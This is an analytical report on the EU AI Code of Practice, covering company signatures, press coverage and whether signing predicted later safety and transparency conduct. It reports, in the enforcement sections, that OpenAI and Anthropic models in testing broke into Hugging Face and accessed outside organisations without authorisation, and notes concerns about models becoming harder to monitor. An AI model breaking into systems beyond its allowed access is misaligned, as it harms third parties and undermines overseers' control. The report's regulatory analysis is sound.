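| Company | Chapters signed | Confirmed on the record | Reported by anonymous sources |
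|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three | First request and follow-up questions | Formal proceedings planned |
| Anthropic | All three | First request and follow-up questions | Formal proceedings planned |
| Google | All three | Nothing | Nothing |
| xAI | Safety and Security | Nothing | Nothing |
| Meta | None | Nothing | Nothing |

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during security testing its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the Commission's handling of these incidents as the first real test of its new enforcement powers.

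On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions. ECO reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, and asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

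Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. It cited people familiar with the matter, unnamed because the information was confidential. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so the plan may change. The Commission would also have to address the Act's exemptions for research, since the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

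These cases are consistent with the European Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. The Code covers incident reports, security and risk assessment, so signatories have little reason to object when officials ask about those subjects.

The cases weaken the reasoning behind the warning to Meta, which was that officials would know less about companies outside the Code. In November Virkkunen complained that they knew too little about OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. She confirmed that the two companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, a problem that signing the Code can't fix.

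Her public criticism has also been aimed more at companies that signed. In October, responding to a journalist's question, she discussed industry warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said such statements might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not release it. No EU official is known to have criticised Meta's refusal as sharply.

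Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models were involved in high-profile hacking incidents before the August requests. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that she knew of incidents at other companies. If refusing to sign had made the Commission much more suspicious of Meta, one might expect Meta to have received follow-up questions like those sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, but none has become public. The incidents may have differed in seriousness, however, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

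Meta did receive one request for information from the Commission, on 2 December, but it was under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, officials asked whether apps that create fake nude images were available or spreading on Meta's services. They sent similar questions to Google Play, Google Search and Apple's App Store. Google had signed the Code and Meta had not, so the request had nothing to do with signatures. The Commission's investigation of X over images made with Grok also falls under the Digital Services Act.

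### Why the evidence is limited

The Commission has named only a few of the companies it contacted. In August, Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none replied immediately. The safety list has about ten companies, all developers of advanced models, so Meta or xAI could easily be on it. Their inclusion would not show that the Commission was punishing a refusal, because full signatories were on the same list. Evidence of punishment would have to be more specific, such as questions put only to non-signatories, or repeated requests to Meta about practices that officials accepted from others.

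The Commission had also been able to enforce the rules for only four months. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that requests are normally the first step and that investigations could follow. The warning could still come true in 2027, because Meta's older models must also comply by August of that year.

Scrutiny may also come from outside the AI Office. Mätzler notes that the office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. Many businesses build on Llama, and any of them could complain if Meta's documentation was inadequate. The article on Mondaq points out that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry. Signatories face the same risk, though a company that follows an approved text can answer a complaint more easily.

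The AI Office also has limited capacity to treat non-signatories differently. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites an unnamed Commission official who said in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. With so few people, officials are likely to start with dangerous incidents and missing documents, and have little time left to examine a company just because it chose another way to comply. The same official said the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, which was a friendlier message than Regnier's a year earlier and was not limited to signatories.

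Members of the European Parliament disagreed about how the AI Office should use its resources. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said he hoped the office would not waste energy on "niche concerns" and would follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper wanted more pressure on developers of advanced models, and in November they joined an open letter calling for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, including evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on what companies report about themselves.

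Taken literally, their demand would put more pressure on signatories than on Meta, because the Commission can't hold Meta to a Code it didn't sign. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months will shape whether developers treat the Code as a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture. If signatories face the first proceedings and Meta faces none, other companies may conclude that signing brings extra commitments and little protection. Two unusual cases wouldn't justify that conclusion, but company lawyers might still reach it.

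### American pressure

The Commission also has political reasons to be careful with Meta. Donald Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of targeting American companies. Soares reports that after the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi there was a danger that Washington would also see enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes similar pressure to scale back enforcement of that law.

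A case against Meta over its refusal would be especially awkward because the American government had already accused the Commission of forcing companies to sign a supposedly voluntary text. Extra scrutiny of the most prominent company that declined would seem to support that accusation. Officials therefore have a strong incentive to base any action against Meta on a specific breach of the Act, which the law also requires.

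But American pressure doesn't explain why the known questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also American. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Commission is willing to risk a dispute with Washington when it has a serious incident to investigate.

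## How did the press and civil society read the three choices?

News reports in July 2025 mostly treated the three decisions as a dispute about innovation and quoted the companies first. Meta got the bluntest headlines. Google's complaints got almost as much attention as its signature, and some reports said xAI backed the Code but didn't mention the two chapters it hadn't signed. Commentary on Meta was mostly critical. Campaign groups focused more on the Code's contents and how the Commission would enforce it than on who had signed.

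### Eighteen news reports

The counts in this table are an informal tally from a small sample of 18 English-language news reports published from 18 July to 1 August 2025. The reports are not fully independent, because most draw on Joel Kaplan's LinkedIn post, Kent Walker's blog post or short Reuters articles. Sorting the reports by theme took some judgement, and another reader might classify a few differently.

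| | Mainly about Meta | Mainly about Google | Mainly about xAI | Full list of signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The company's own words come first | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives the Commission's response to a company's choice | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Main theme: innovation | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Main theme: transatlantic politics | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Main theme: safety | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
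| Main theme: copyright | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main theme: something else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Kroet's headline for Euronews and the headline on a Reuters story in The Star both used the verb "rebuffs" for Meta's decision. Music Business Worldwide and Cyber Daily's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice, refuses to sign* (2025) used "rejects". ChannelNews' *Meta Snubs EU AI Code, Microsoft Set to Sign* and ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* were the most colourful. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* included Meta's reason, while the headlines in Engadget and The Brussels Times reported only that the company would not sign.

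None of this is good evidence of hostility. Meta had made a point of refusing in public, and "rebuffs" is a short way to say that.

All five headlines on Google said it was signing or joining, but three added its reservations. Kroet's headline and Reuters' *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns* (2025) both included "despite concerns". The full headline of Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) said Google had warned that the Code could "cripple" Europe's technology ambitions. Google's own wording was much milder. It wrote that the Act and the Code "risk slowing" AI in Europe. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was the plainest of the five.

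Headlines also measured Google against Meta. Brussels Signal began its headline with "Unlike Meta", and Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) ended with the same contrast. Google had made some of the same complaints twelve days after Meta, but these headlines portrayed it as the cooperative company.

Sixteen of the 18 reports opened with the company they were about. The exceptions were the Reuters story in The Star, which opened with Microsoft's president, and *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), which opened with the Commission's announcement. Starting with whoever made the news is normal, but it meant that readers usually read the charge of over-reach before they learned what the Code asks for. None of the ten reports on Meta named a measure that goes beyond the AI Act or pointed out that Kaplan hadn't named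 one either.

Four of those ten reported the Commission's warning that companies outside the Code might face more scrutiny. The Brussels Times put it in the last paragraph. ChannelNews overstated it, saying that such companies "will face" heightened scrutiny when the spokesperson had said "may". Among the reports on Google, only Brussels Signal's cited anyone from the Commission. It cited Henna Virkkunen, who was defending the rules in general, not answering Walker.

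Six of the ten reports on Meta made clear that the AI Act would still apply to the company, which is the most important fact for readers and was easy to obscure. Outside the sample, PPC Land's headline *Microsoft to sign EU AI code while Meta refuses compliance* presented a refusal to sign as a refusal to comply. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) correctly reported on the day of Meta's announcement that the company would have to work out its own way to meet the law's requirements.

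### Why innovation crowded out safety

Half of the reports were mainly about whether EU rules hold back AI. This was the companies' own framing, and it matched the EU's new priorities. EPRS observed in August 2025 that the Code was supposed to clarify a law from the Commission's previous term, but that the EU's priorities had since shifted towards competitiveness. It saw a tension between turning the Act into technical rules and simplifying those rules at the same time.

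Four reports linked the decisions to American politics. Engadget called Kaplan's post part of a "PR battle" against European AI rules and noted that Meta had an ally in President Trump, who had called the rules "a form of taxation" in April. Gulf Today recalled that Meta had also said it would ban political advertising in the EU instead of applying new rules on it. City AM's *Meta* used the subheading "Silicon Valley vs Brussels", which doesn't fit the facts very well because most of the large American developers signed. The same article reports that OpenAI had signed and that Microsoft was preparing to.

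No report on Meta was mainly about safety, even though safety takes up most of the Code. General news outlets usually explained the Code by describing its copyright rules. Engadget, ITPro, Cyber Daily and The Brussels Times all wrote that it stops companies from training on pirated or stolen material. This overstates the Code's rule on piracy, which covers only crawling. Music Business Worldwide, which had the most expertise on the subject, more accurately described the commitment as one about how companies collect content. The Brussels Times also wrote that developers must let users opt out of AI tools, when the opt-out is actually for copyright owners.

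Most of Cyber Daily's article was unrelated to the Code and covered Meta's use of social media posts to train AI, including a dispute with German consumer advocates. The outlet seems to have treated Meta's refusal to sign as one of many complaints about the company and data.

Other mistakes favoured Meta by making Kaplan's position look more widely shared than it was. Brussels Signal wrote that the business leaders behind the "Stop the Clock" letter wanted the EU to "ditch the AI Act altogether", when they had asked for a two-year delay. City AM put the number of companies behind the letter at over 110, though only 46 leaders had originally signed it.

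### Did reports notice what xAI left out?

Most press reports said that xAI was signing only one chapter of the code, but few explained what that meant. The headline on Shah's Reuters story named the chapter, and Shah explained that there were three in all and that xAI had not said whether it would sign the other two. A careful reader would have understood xAI's position, except that the story did not mention that xAI still had to meet the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

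Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025) had a blunter headline, which added that the company "Skips Other Code Provisions". Its summary described xAI as "opting out of transparency and copyright mandates", but no provider can opt out of those duties, because they come from the Act. The article ended by calling xAI a "pro-safety innovator", offering no evidence beyond the company's post and signature.

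Two other reports also obscured the fact that xAI had signed only part of the code. The Decoder updated its Google story to say that xAI had "reluctantly agreed to support the Code of Practice". The update quoted xAI's complaints but did not mention that the company was signing only one chapter. The opening of Bertuzzi's 1 August report for MLex listed xAI with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as developers that had "signed on", without qualification.

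Kroet's account, also on 1 August, was the clearest. Drawing on the Commission's statement, she reported which chapter xAI had signed and that it would have to show compliance on the other two subjects by alternative means. TechInformed, writing just after the duties took effect, also separated xAI from the full signatories. It added that the list contained no Chinese companies, which most coverage had missed.

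Press descriptions of xAI depended a good deal on when they were published. On 31 July journalists had only the company's post, which opened with safety. A day later they also had the Commission's list, which showed xAI separately from the other signatories.

### Was Meta's refusal principled or evasive?

Opinion pieces that defend the refusal outright are hard to find. That may reflect who writes about EU technology law as much as what people think of the refusal. The case for Meta is scattered across news analysis and the doubts of people who accepted the Code.

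City AM came closest to a sympathetic reading of Meta's refusal, writing that it reflected a wider frustration in Silicon Valley with EU rules that change faster than many companies can follow. It added that critics thought the Code brought complexity and new risks, particularly on copyright and the disclosure of datasets. TechInformed wrote that most of the big developers had signed despite their misgivings. It quoted Microsoft's head of European government affairs, who said in announcing her company's signature that the Act "would benefit from simplification". Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer who took part in the Code's working group, called the text "a best effort starting point" produced under time pressure.

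The best argument for Meta is that a voluntary code means something only if companies are free to turn it down. If a company thinks the text oversteps the law and doubts that it will comply, saying so is more honest than signing and then reading every "appropriate" as loosely as possible. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) considers the Code valuable for global governance but also treats staying out as legitimate: companies that don't sign remain bound by the Act but can report on their compliance in a different way.

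Meta's critics mostly questioned its motives. Engadget asked why the company would "kick up a (public) fuss" about a voluntary document, and concluded that Meta was campaigning against the law. City AM, though sympathetic, also raised the possibility that Meta wanted to shape the rules for AI on its own terms. The newspaper noted that Meta was starting to make money from Llama and becoming less open with it, after years of criticism that Llama's licence was too restrictive to count as open source.

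InsideHook's *Meta Pushes Back Against the EU’s AI Code of Practice* suggested that the Code's rules on pirated material might conflict with Meta's practice. Its writer disclosed that Meta had used several of the writer's own books. The suspicion of a conflict is reasonable, though Anthropic had a similar problem and signed. A promise about future crawling would also have done little about books Meta had already copied.

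*The Week in AI Governance*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2025, made a stronger criticism. It argued that the press had missed the main story, which was that every important AI company except Meta had now backed the safety chapter. In its view, this considerably strengthened the companies' earlier promises and added a way to enforce them, so even Anthropic would have to improve in places. In the sample of news reports, only the two on xAI were mainly about safety, which supports the complaint about coverage.

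xAI's signature makes this argument harder for Meta to answer, because Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter and has never explained why it didn't. There is a possible explanation, which is that the external tests and regular reports in that chapter are the parts of the Code that most clearly go beyond the Act. If Kaplan had said this, the refusal would look a good deal more principled. As it is, outsiders can't tell whether Meta objected to particular duties or to being supervised at all.

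### AI safety organisations

Groups that work on severe risks from AI liked the Code, especially its safety chapter. In *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025), written after the Code came out but before Kaplan's post, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety noted that the Code made formal commitments of practices that parts of the AI safety community had long asked for, such as public safety frameworks. The Center predicted that AI providers would "likely comply", because the Act was binding and the Code reduced their legal uncertainty. It also suggested that winning a similar law in the United States might no longer be a priority.

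The prediction was right about most of the large Western developers but wrong about Meta, which refused to sign. The same issue of the newsletter described Meta as a newly powerful competitor that had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, was offering some researchers nine-figure pay packages and had raised its planned capital spending for 2025 to $72 billion. Meta's refusal weakens the newsletter's point about American law, because a voluntary European code can't replace legislation when a developer of that size declines to sign it. The Center for AI Safety also overstated the reward for following the Code when it wrote that regulators would assume signatories were complying with the Act, since the Commission grants no such presumption.

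Later discussion of the code could leave Meta out. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that most "companies that matter" had signed and named Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The list omits Meta and includes xAI without qualification. That makes sense in a talk about risk management, since xAI had signed the only chapter that deals with severe risks. Publishers would also have wanted to know that it had not signed the other two chapters.

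### Digital rights groups and rightsholders

Human rights and digital rights organisations said less about the three companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, reposted the Reuters (2025) story about Microsoft and Meta under its own headline, in which Meta "claims" that the Code could stifle innovation. The verb puts some distance between the Centre and Kaplan's argument, but one word in a headline is weak evidence of what an organisation thinks.

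A year later, groups in this field were more interested in another part of the Act, the new duty to label AI-generated content. Soares discussed it with the think tank Interface and with EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation. Regardless of who had signed the Code, both doubted that labels would do enough, because people can be swayed by a chatbot or a fake image even when they know what it is.

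Rightsholders such as publishers, authors and music companies had a much more direct stake, and they thought the Code's commitments were too weak, while Meta's Kaplan thought they went too far. German publishers found the copyright chapter unclear, and a Swedish group had found a draft of it too narrow. On 30 July 2025, the day Google announced its signature, a broad coalition of European and international rightsholder organisations called the Code and the documents published with it a missed opportunity to protect creative work.

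Groups that wanted a stricter Code had no reason to welcome Meta's refusal to sign it. Even a weak commitment is better for a publisher than none, so a publisher could want a stricter text and still want Meta to sign the weak one without contradiction.

Music Business Worldwide reports that Sony Music and Warner Music had sent letters to AI companies refusing consent for their music or lyrics to be used for training. Whether such a letter counts as a valid opt-out is for the courts to decide. Meta's refusal to sign the code doesn't affect the answer, because its duty to respect opt-outs comes from the Act. But the record companies do lose a published procedure for complaining if Meta ignores them.

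The trade publication Music Business Worldwide also pointed out that some companies that had promised to sign the Code were among the many developers accused of taking copyrighted work from pirate sites. One was Anthropic, which music publishers were suing over song lyrics when it endorsed the Code.

### Industry associations

Technology lobby groups mostly agreed with Meta about the code's text. Eight digital associations had complained about the drafts in January 2025, and in July CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, said the final version still placed a disproportionate burden on developers. Its members include both Google, which signed the code, and Meta, which refused.

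Smaller technology companies had different interests, because many build products on other companies' models and depend on those models' documentation and safety. The Digital SME Alliance represents small and medium-sized technology companies in Europe. In the summer of 2026, according to Soares, it called the Hugging Face break-in "an uncomfortable coincidence" just before the Commission gained the power to fine providers, and complained that Europe had responded with silence. It did not ask for lighter treatment of the big developers that summer. That puts it closer to the safety organisations than to the large companies' lobby groups, at least on this subject.

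### The open letter of July 2026

Shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen. They urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", and argued that the credibility of the whole system depended on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". They wanted their view on record before the Commission's first decisions, so that nobody could dismiss it as criticism after the fact. SaferAI, which works on managing the risks of advanced AI, was one of the organisations behind the letter. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

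Touzet thought the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, since by her count only about 35 people there worked on enforcement. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned officials not to neglect biological risks or loss of control merely because those had not yet produced a visible "warning shot". The passages Soares quotes do not single out companies that refused to sign.

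By that test, OpenAI and Anthropic come near the front of the queue even though they signed the whole Code, and Meta's place depends on how capable its models are. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, since signing the Code does not make a developer's dangerous model any safer. Meta's refusal to sign in 2025 counts neither for nor against it, whereas *The Week in AI Governance* argued that Meta's absence was what people should have noticed.

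Press coverage had moved the same way. In July 2025, none of the ten reports on Meta had been mainly about safety. Safety was near the top of Soares's report of 30 July 2026, which opened with the new powers and the break-in at Hugging Face. An AI agent running on two models from OpenAI, a full signatory, had broken into the company's systems days before the powers took effect. Soares gave Meta's refusal a single clause and mistakenly attributed xAI's partial signature to "X", the social network.

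## Did signing predict how the companies behaved afterwards?

Signing the Code predicted little about how the five companies behaved between August 2025 and early December 2026. Meta did not sign, but it published a safety framework, a safety report on its main new model and summaries of its training data, much as the signatories did. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed every chapter and still released models without the training-content summary that the AI Act requires. Signing seems to have had the clearest effect at xAI, which rewrote its safety framework to follow the one chapter it had signed.

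The table applies four tests to each company. "Not established" means the evidence doesn't settle whether the company passed or failed. The summary column gives the model's release date, followed by the date on the summary.

| Company (chapters signed) | Published safety framework | Safety report with major models | Training-content summary | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (none) | 14 July 2025; updated by July 2026 | Muse Spark, 2026; exact date not established | Muse Spark: 8 April 2026, 8 July 2026. Muse Image: 7 July 2026, 6 July 2026 | Not established |
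| xAI (Safety and Security) | 20 August 2025; 30 December 2025; 30 June 2026 | Grok 4: six weeks late, August 2025. Grok 4.1: November 2025. Grok 4.5 and 4.6: not established | Grok 4.5: 14 July 2026, 8 July 2026. Grok 4.6: both 12 August 2026 | Cyber tests by unnamed outsiders, by December 2025; later tests not established |
| Google (all) | 22 September 2025; updated by July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro: November 2025, 2 July 2026. Gemma 4: 2 April 2026, 31 July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025, by Google's account |
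| OpenAI (all) | 15 April 2025; 28 May 2026 | With major releases, by its own account of July 2026 | GPT-5.2: 11 December 2025, 30 July 2026. GPT-5.5: 23 April 2026, 29 July 2026 | Outside testers, by its own account of July 2026 |
| Anthropic (all) | 14 May 2025; version 3.0, February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, by October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1: 5 August 2025, none found. Claude Opus 5: 23 July 2026, 24 July 2026 | Promised in its framework; tests of particular models not established |

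### Frameworks and safety reports

All five companies had a published framework, so the first test doesn't separate Meta from the rest. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such frameworks, including one from each of the five, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Some signatories still hadn't revised their frameworks by November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* compared company frameworks with the Code's measures. OpenAI and Anthropic were using versions from before the Code, while Google and xAI had updated theirs since signing. Meta's version was dated 14 July 2025, four days before Joel Kaplan announced that the company wouldn't sign.

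By the following summer all five had published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, links this to approaching American and European deadlines. It criticizes the group as a whole for frameworks that sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

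Anthropic was the most enthusiastic American signatory, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it also dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would continue development if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute wants changes in that version reversed.

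This episode also shows how a signature might constrain a company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the Code's rule that signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model according to whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic can change its own policy at will, but it would have to withdraw from the Code to escape that rule, and people would notice. The protection is limited because each signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

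Signatories' frameworks didn't always match the Code's list of risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a framework with four main risk domains and only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment is close to loss of control, which the Code requires signatories to treat as a systemic risk.

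Google did publish this report when it released the model, and the other full signatories also have a record of publishing such reports. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) links to a detailed report on Claude Sonnet 5.5's tests and safeguards, called a system card.

Although Meta didn't sign the Code, it published a safety and preparedness report for Muse Spark. According to PulseAugur, a site that summarizes research automatically, the report covers chemical, biological and cyber threats. Early tests apparently suggested high chemical and biological risk, and Meta says it added several layers of safeguards before release. Meta therefore made public much of what the Code's safety chapter asks signatories to report to the AI Office. The summary doesn't give enough detail to show whether Meta's tests were as thorough as those the Code requires.

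### How xAI rewrote its framework

xAI had more to change than the other signatories, because it had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed on 20 August, three weeks after the company said it would sign. It covers malicious use and loss of control. xAI had already promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024, so signing may have hurried it along, but can't have been the only reason for it.

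The next version was about California. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated on 30 December, declares in its opening that it complies with the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB-53, which took effect two days later. It sets two numerical limits for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, in an internal test developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
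- It must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

The second limit is generous, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. But outsiders can run MASK themselves to check whether a Grok model meets the limit.

Six months later, xAI replaced its December framework with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June and plainly follows the Code. The new framework cites the safety chapter in its footnotes and adopts the chapter's four compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation, which the December version had not treated as a separate risk. It also follows the Code's order of work. xAI identifies a risk, gathers information, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the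 result is acceptable. The company promises a full assessment at least once a year.

xAI also paid more attention to cyberattacks. In December it had relied on training its models to refuse openly criminal requests, because outside tests had found them less capable than a human professional. By June it treated cyberattacks as a core risk, with dedicated tests, filters and monitoring. More capable models could explain that change just as well as the Code, but the borrowed European terminology is harder to explain without the signature.

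The new framework is also harder to check. It drops the two numerical limits and the names of the tests, and it refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" without saying what they are, although the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers. The phrase appears in two sentences that match a passage in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a month earlier, word for word. OpenAI's document goes on to set out tiers for three of the four risks. Perhaps both companies drew on a common source. xAI's public text adopts the Code's procedure but omits some of the content outsiders would need to hold the company to its commitments.

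In December xAI wrote that it worked with government bodies, private testing firms and academics to identify the steps at which safeguards could stop someone building a weapon. In June xAI still wrote that it works to identify those steps, but it also removed the mention of outside help from that sentence.

xAI may still have kept its commitments, because the unredacted framework it has to send the AI Office may include the tiers.

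### What xAI published with its models

xAI published a model card for Grok 4, a short report on its tests and safeguards, on 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the model's release. It then published cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 when those models came out in September and November. That was an improvement on July. Whether xAI did the same for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 in 2026 is not established. A missing card wouldn't in itself breach the Code, which requires a report to the AI Office, not to the public.

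xAI did better on training-data transparency in 2026 than its refusal to sign the transparency and copyright chapters might suggest. It dated its summary for Grok 4.5 six days before placing the model on the EU market. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) and its updated summary for Grok 4.6 are each dated the day the model was released in the EU. Earlier, however, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, had named xAI alongside OpenAI and Google as having failed to publish such summaries.

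xAI ticked "No" in response to the summary template's question about whether it had signed the Code's commitments on copyright opt-outs. Maynard took this to mean that the company hadn't signed the Code at all, and called it the first non-signatory in his dataset to publish a summary. But xAI had signed the safety chapter, and the dataset already contained a summary from Meta, which had refused to sign the Code.

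### The investigation of X over Grok

In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok. Manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material had appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. X and xAI belong to the same group, but the investigation concerns X's duties as a platform under the Digital Services Act, not the Code or the AI Act's rules on models. Opening an investigation is also not a finding that anyone broke the law, so it can't show that xAI broke a promise it made in the safety chapter.

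xAI's signature committed it to little on sexualised images, which are not among the Code's four compulsory risks. xAI had to consider risks to fundamental rights, but it could have set this one aside by arguing that much less capable models can also make fake nudes. Anyone who expected Grok to be safe for the people in its users' photographs because xAI signed the "safety" chapter in July 2025 would have been badly wrong, even if xAI had kept every commitment.

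Legislators later amended the AI Act to address the problem. Help Net Security reports that, since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies whether or not a company has signed the code.

In August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin criticised xAI's training-content summary on a related point. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes that the summary's section on illegal content doesn't mention removing child sexual abuse material. The lab also says the section mentions no relevant measures at all. That is too harsh, because xAI describes filters, keyword rules and classifiers for illegal content in general. But a sentence about child sexual abuse material would have been an obvious thing to include, since the Grok investigation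 had been open for months by then.

### Signatories were late with their training-content summaries

Companies that signed the Code were no quicker than those that didn't to publish a summary of their training content, which the law requires of every provider, separately from the Code. A provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the summary is meant partly to help people exercise their rights under copyright and data protection law.

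In December 2025, the digital policy think tank Open Future complained in its commentary *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models had been released without a meaningful summary of their training data. All three companies had signed the whole Code. OpenAI and Google had published only brief descriptions of the data in their model cards. In early March 2026, Tech Policy Press still found no summaries from the leading developers.

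The summaries arrived just before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July, more than seven months after the model's release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, also more than seven months after release. The gap was about three months for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), and about four months for Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026).

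These gaps may overstate the delays, because the documents show when they were last updated, not when they were first published. Maynard had a summary for GPT-5.5 by 23 July, six days before the date on OpenAI's current version. But no summaries existed in early March, so those for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were at least twelve weeks late.

Meta published its training summary on time for one model, but its timing for another is unclear. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark states that the company placed the model on the EU market on 8 April 2026, so the AI Act's duties applied to it from that date. The document is a second version, dated 8 July. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) notes that the first version is missing, so Meta may have published on time or three months late. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its image model, Muse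 Image, is dated one day before the model's EU release. Meta had fewer chances to be late than Google or OpenAI, because Muse Spark was its first major language model since the duty to publish these summaries began.

Anthropic improved over the same year. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 4.1* reports no summary for a model Anthropic released three days after the duty took effect. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's July 2026 model had a summary dated one day after release.

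The threat of fines explains this timing better than whether a company signed. Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all have summaries dated in the five weeks before enforcement began, regardless of what each had signed. After that, companies tended to release new models with their summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the company began rolling the model out.

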